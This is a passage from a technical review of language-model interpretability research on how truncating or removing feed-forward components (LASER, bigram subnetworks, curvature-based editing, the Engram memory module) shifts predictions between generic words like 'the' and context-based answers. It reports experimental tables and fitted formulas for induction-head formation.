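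On the questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation, it had mostly answered with words such as "a", "the" and "of". Chen and colleagues attribute these earlier answers to stored associations such as "in the". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the components that LASER discards, the model predicted either frequent words or wrong answers of the right type. They propose instead that the matrix contains several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic word. "The" would then be a by-product of this conflict rather than a stored successor of "in".

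An experimenter could separate these explanations by measuring how much the discarded components add to the logit of "the" in prompts with many subjects. The amount should be about the same after every "in" if it comes from a stored bigram, and should vary with the subject if it comes from a conflict between answers.

### "Madrid is located in"

Chen and colleagues applied LASER to Pythia-1B, one of a family of open models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", they kept 1.25% of the rank of the last feed-forward layer's input matrix, or 25 of 2,048 components. The table by Chen and colleagues gives these probabilities for the next token:

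| Next token | Full model | Truncated model |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| "Spain" | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| "a" | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| "southern" | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| "northern" | 0.021 | 0.046 |

The odds of "Spain" against "the" rise from 0.16 to about 11, which agrees with the ratios in the paper's text. The probability of "Spain" rose partly because truncation lowered "the" and "a", and partly because it raised "Spain" relative to other tokens, by about half a logit. If truncation had only lowered "the" and "a", every other token's probability would have grown by a factor of 2.25. That would put "northern" at 0.047 and "southern" at 0.052, close to the measured values, but "Spain" at only 0.178, compared with the measured 0.300.

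No induction head could have copied "Spain", because the word does not appear in the prompt. The example therefore shows competition between two kinds of stored knowledge, a generic continuation and a fact about Madrid. Chen and colleagues classify it as reasoning because the answer depends on several tokens of the prompt. The prediction "the" is not necessarily an error, since the full model continued with "the north of Spain", which is grammatical, though wrong about Madrid. When the prompt was "Madrid is located in the country of", the model produced "Spain" without any truncation.

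Chen and colleagues found a similar shift away from "the" on 20 other factual prompts, in Pythia models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters.

### Names and word problems

In a second task, indirect object identification, the answer is in the context. In "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 Small ranked "Mary" first, followed by "them", "the" and "John". Truncating some late feed-forward layers lowered the probabilities of "them" and "the".

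On 100 such sentences, Pythia-1B at 14,000 training steps gave the correct name an average probability 2.3 times that of "the", and truncation raised the ratio to 12.3. Truncation therefore mainly strengthened a preference that was already correct on average. This is evidence that late feed-forward layers favor generic words over an answer from the context. A simple induction head doesn't produce that answer, because it would copy the word after the earlier "to" in the prompt, which is "a". Earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues traced the task to a circuit of several attention heads that copies the name occurring only once.

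They also tested GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. Each cell gives accuracy without and with truncation:

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 72.2% → 74.4% | 78.2% → 77.0% | 82.7% → 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% → 46.1% | 50.0% → 50.7% | 57.6% → 55.9% | 56.0% → 53.8% |
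| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6% → 73.6% | 74.7% → 75.6% | 78.5% → 77.7% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

Truncation helped when the prompt contained one or two examples and hurt when it contained four or eight. Only Phi-3's gain with one example is large. The test set has about 1,300 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and the Llama gains are no larger than that. If truncation generally improved the use of context, it is unclear why more examples would remove the benefit. Truncation may help the model adopt the right answer format, which eight examples already make clear, but the experiment does not test this.

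### The order of learning in Pythia

Pythia learned in the same order as the small models. In Pythia-1B, "the" became the dominant prediction on the name task after about 10 steps. The correct name began to rise after about 500 steps, but the model started to prefer it to both "the" and the other name only after 2,000. Truncation also began to help at that stage, because the rest of the network had not learned the correct answer before then. In a separate test with 30 prepositions, three Pythia models also learned to predict "the" within about 10 steps.

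Aoyama and colleagues provide an estimate of when induction heads should form in between. They fitted the number of updates before the heads emerge as

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences per batch and C the number of tokens per sequence. Pythia used batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, for which the formula gives about 390 updates. This is roughly 40 times later than "the" and shortly before the correct name begins to rise. The match in timing is suggestive, but the name task also needs other heads, which may explain why the model took until step 2,000 to prefer the correct name.

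The formula held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. To describe how the heads depend on repeated bigrams, Aoyama and colleagues define frequency as the share of positions where the current token A has already appeared before a different token B, and reliability as the chance that B follows A again. Their fitted boundary for the formation of induction heads is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

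If such a repeat is possible at 1% of positions, B must follow again about 89% of the time, compared with 20% if it is possible at half of all positions.

Repetition alone did not produce any head that met the attention criterion when the underlying distribution made each token independent of the one before it, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Some other measures still detected partial induction behavior. Global bigram structure may therefore help induction heads form, even though stored bigrams later compete with them. If so, deleting bigrams from a trained model is very different from training on text without them. The experiments that varied this structure used two-layer models with 50 million parameters, so they do not show how strong the effect is in large models.

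### Deleting the bigram parameters themselves

LASER selects components by their size and their effect on a benchmark, so it doesn't target bigrams directly. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) does, in Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 1 billion parameters. Chang and Bergen froze each model's weights and trained a mask to find a small subset that reproduces bigram predictions when all other weights, except those in the embeddings and normalization layers, are set to zero. In Pythia-1B, a subset containing 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters achieved a correlation of 0.959 with the true bigram model's log-probabilities.

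With these parameters deleted, the full model produced incoherent text that repeated one frequent token, instead of better answers. Deleting the same number of random parameters from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. This is nearly the opposite of the small-model result, where removal suppressed the generic token.

The difference may come from where the bigrams are stored. The largest share of the selected parameters was in the first feed-forward layer, whereas LASER helps most in late layers. In both the full models and their bigram subnetworks, the first layer turns the representation of the current token sharply toward that of the next. Removing the bigram parameters therefore disrupts the input to later layers, including any heads that copy from the context. Chang and Bergen did not test copying separately, so their experiment cannot show whether those heads would have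 worked with intact input.

The late components that LASER removes may still favor generic words, but they are probably not the model's main bigram table. A model with many layers can store the same association in several places, so if it still predicts "the" after one truncation, that prediction could come from bigrams stored elsewhere.

### What else disappears with the stored statistics

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed parts of three late feed-forward layers in OLMo-2 7B. They estimated how strongly the loss responds, on average over many texts, to changes along different directions in the weights. Directions that many inputs use have a strong average effect, while those that matter for only a few texts have a weak one. They removed the weak directions and measured how much of its original accuracy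 the model kept:

| Type of task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit removed much stored knowledge but left the model's use of context mostly intact. The model did slightly worse, not better, on questions with a source text, so there is no sign that the removed components had often overridden the context. These benchmarks are a weak test of whether they did, because the source text usually agrees with the model's stored knowledge.

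Sharma and colleagues found that LASER helped most with facts that appear rarely in the training data, but in OLMo-2 accuracy fell most on the rarest relations. It fell by 78% for companies' chief executives and hardly changed for some common relations. The models and removal methods differ, and LASER uses whichever edit works best on each dataset. A gain from LASER therefore shows only that some truncation helps on that dataset, not that truncating late layers generally uncovers rare facts.

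### Models with a separate memory

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a module called Engram to a language model with 27 billion parameters in total. Engram uses the last two or three tokens to look up vectors in a large table, then adds them to the residual stream. The table is learned and resembles the bigram memory, but its location is known, which makes the stored word sequences easier to remove.

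Switching the module off left 29–44% of the original performance on factual benchmarks, but 81–93% on reading comprehension. This supports the idea that a much larger model also separates stored knowledge from the use of context. But removal again did not improve answers drawn from the context. Cheng and colleagues caution that some of the loss may come from later layers receiving unfamiliar inputs, because the model never trained without the module.

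Engram also has a feature that W_F lacks. Before adding a retrieved vector, the model multiplies it by a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = sigmoid(h · k / √d)

Here h is the normalized residual stream, which already contains information from the context, k is a normalized vector computed from the retrieved entry, and d is their dimension. The gate can approach zero when the entry does not fit the context. If a model learns to do this, removing the memory helps it less. The linear W_F instead adds the same bigram logits after a given token in every context.

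*EngramEdit* (2026) describes a more selective test than switching off a whole module, which cannot show which entry caused a particular answer. After 2,000 successive edits to facts from CounterFact had changed 9,253 table entries, the experimenters disabled only the changes made for the fact being tested. As a control, they disabled the same number of unrelated changes for word sequences of the same length. Recall of an edited fact depended mainly on its own small set of changes. Because the original entries stayed active, the test shows where the new fact was stored without removing the older memory.
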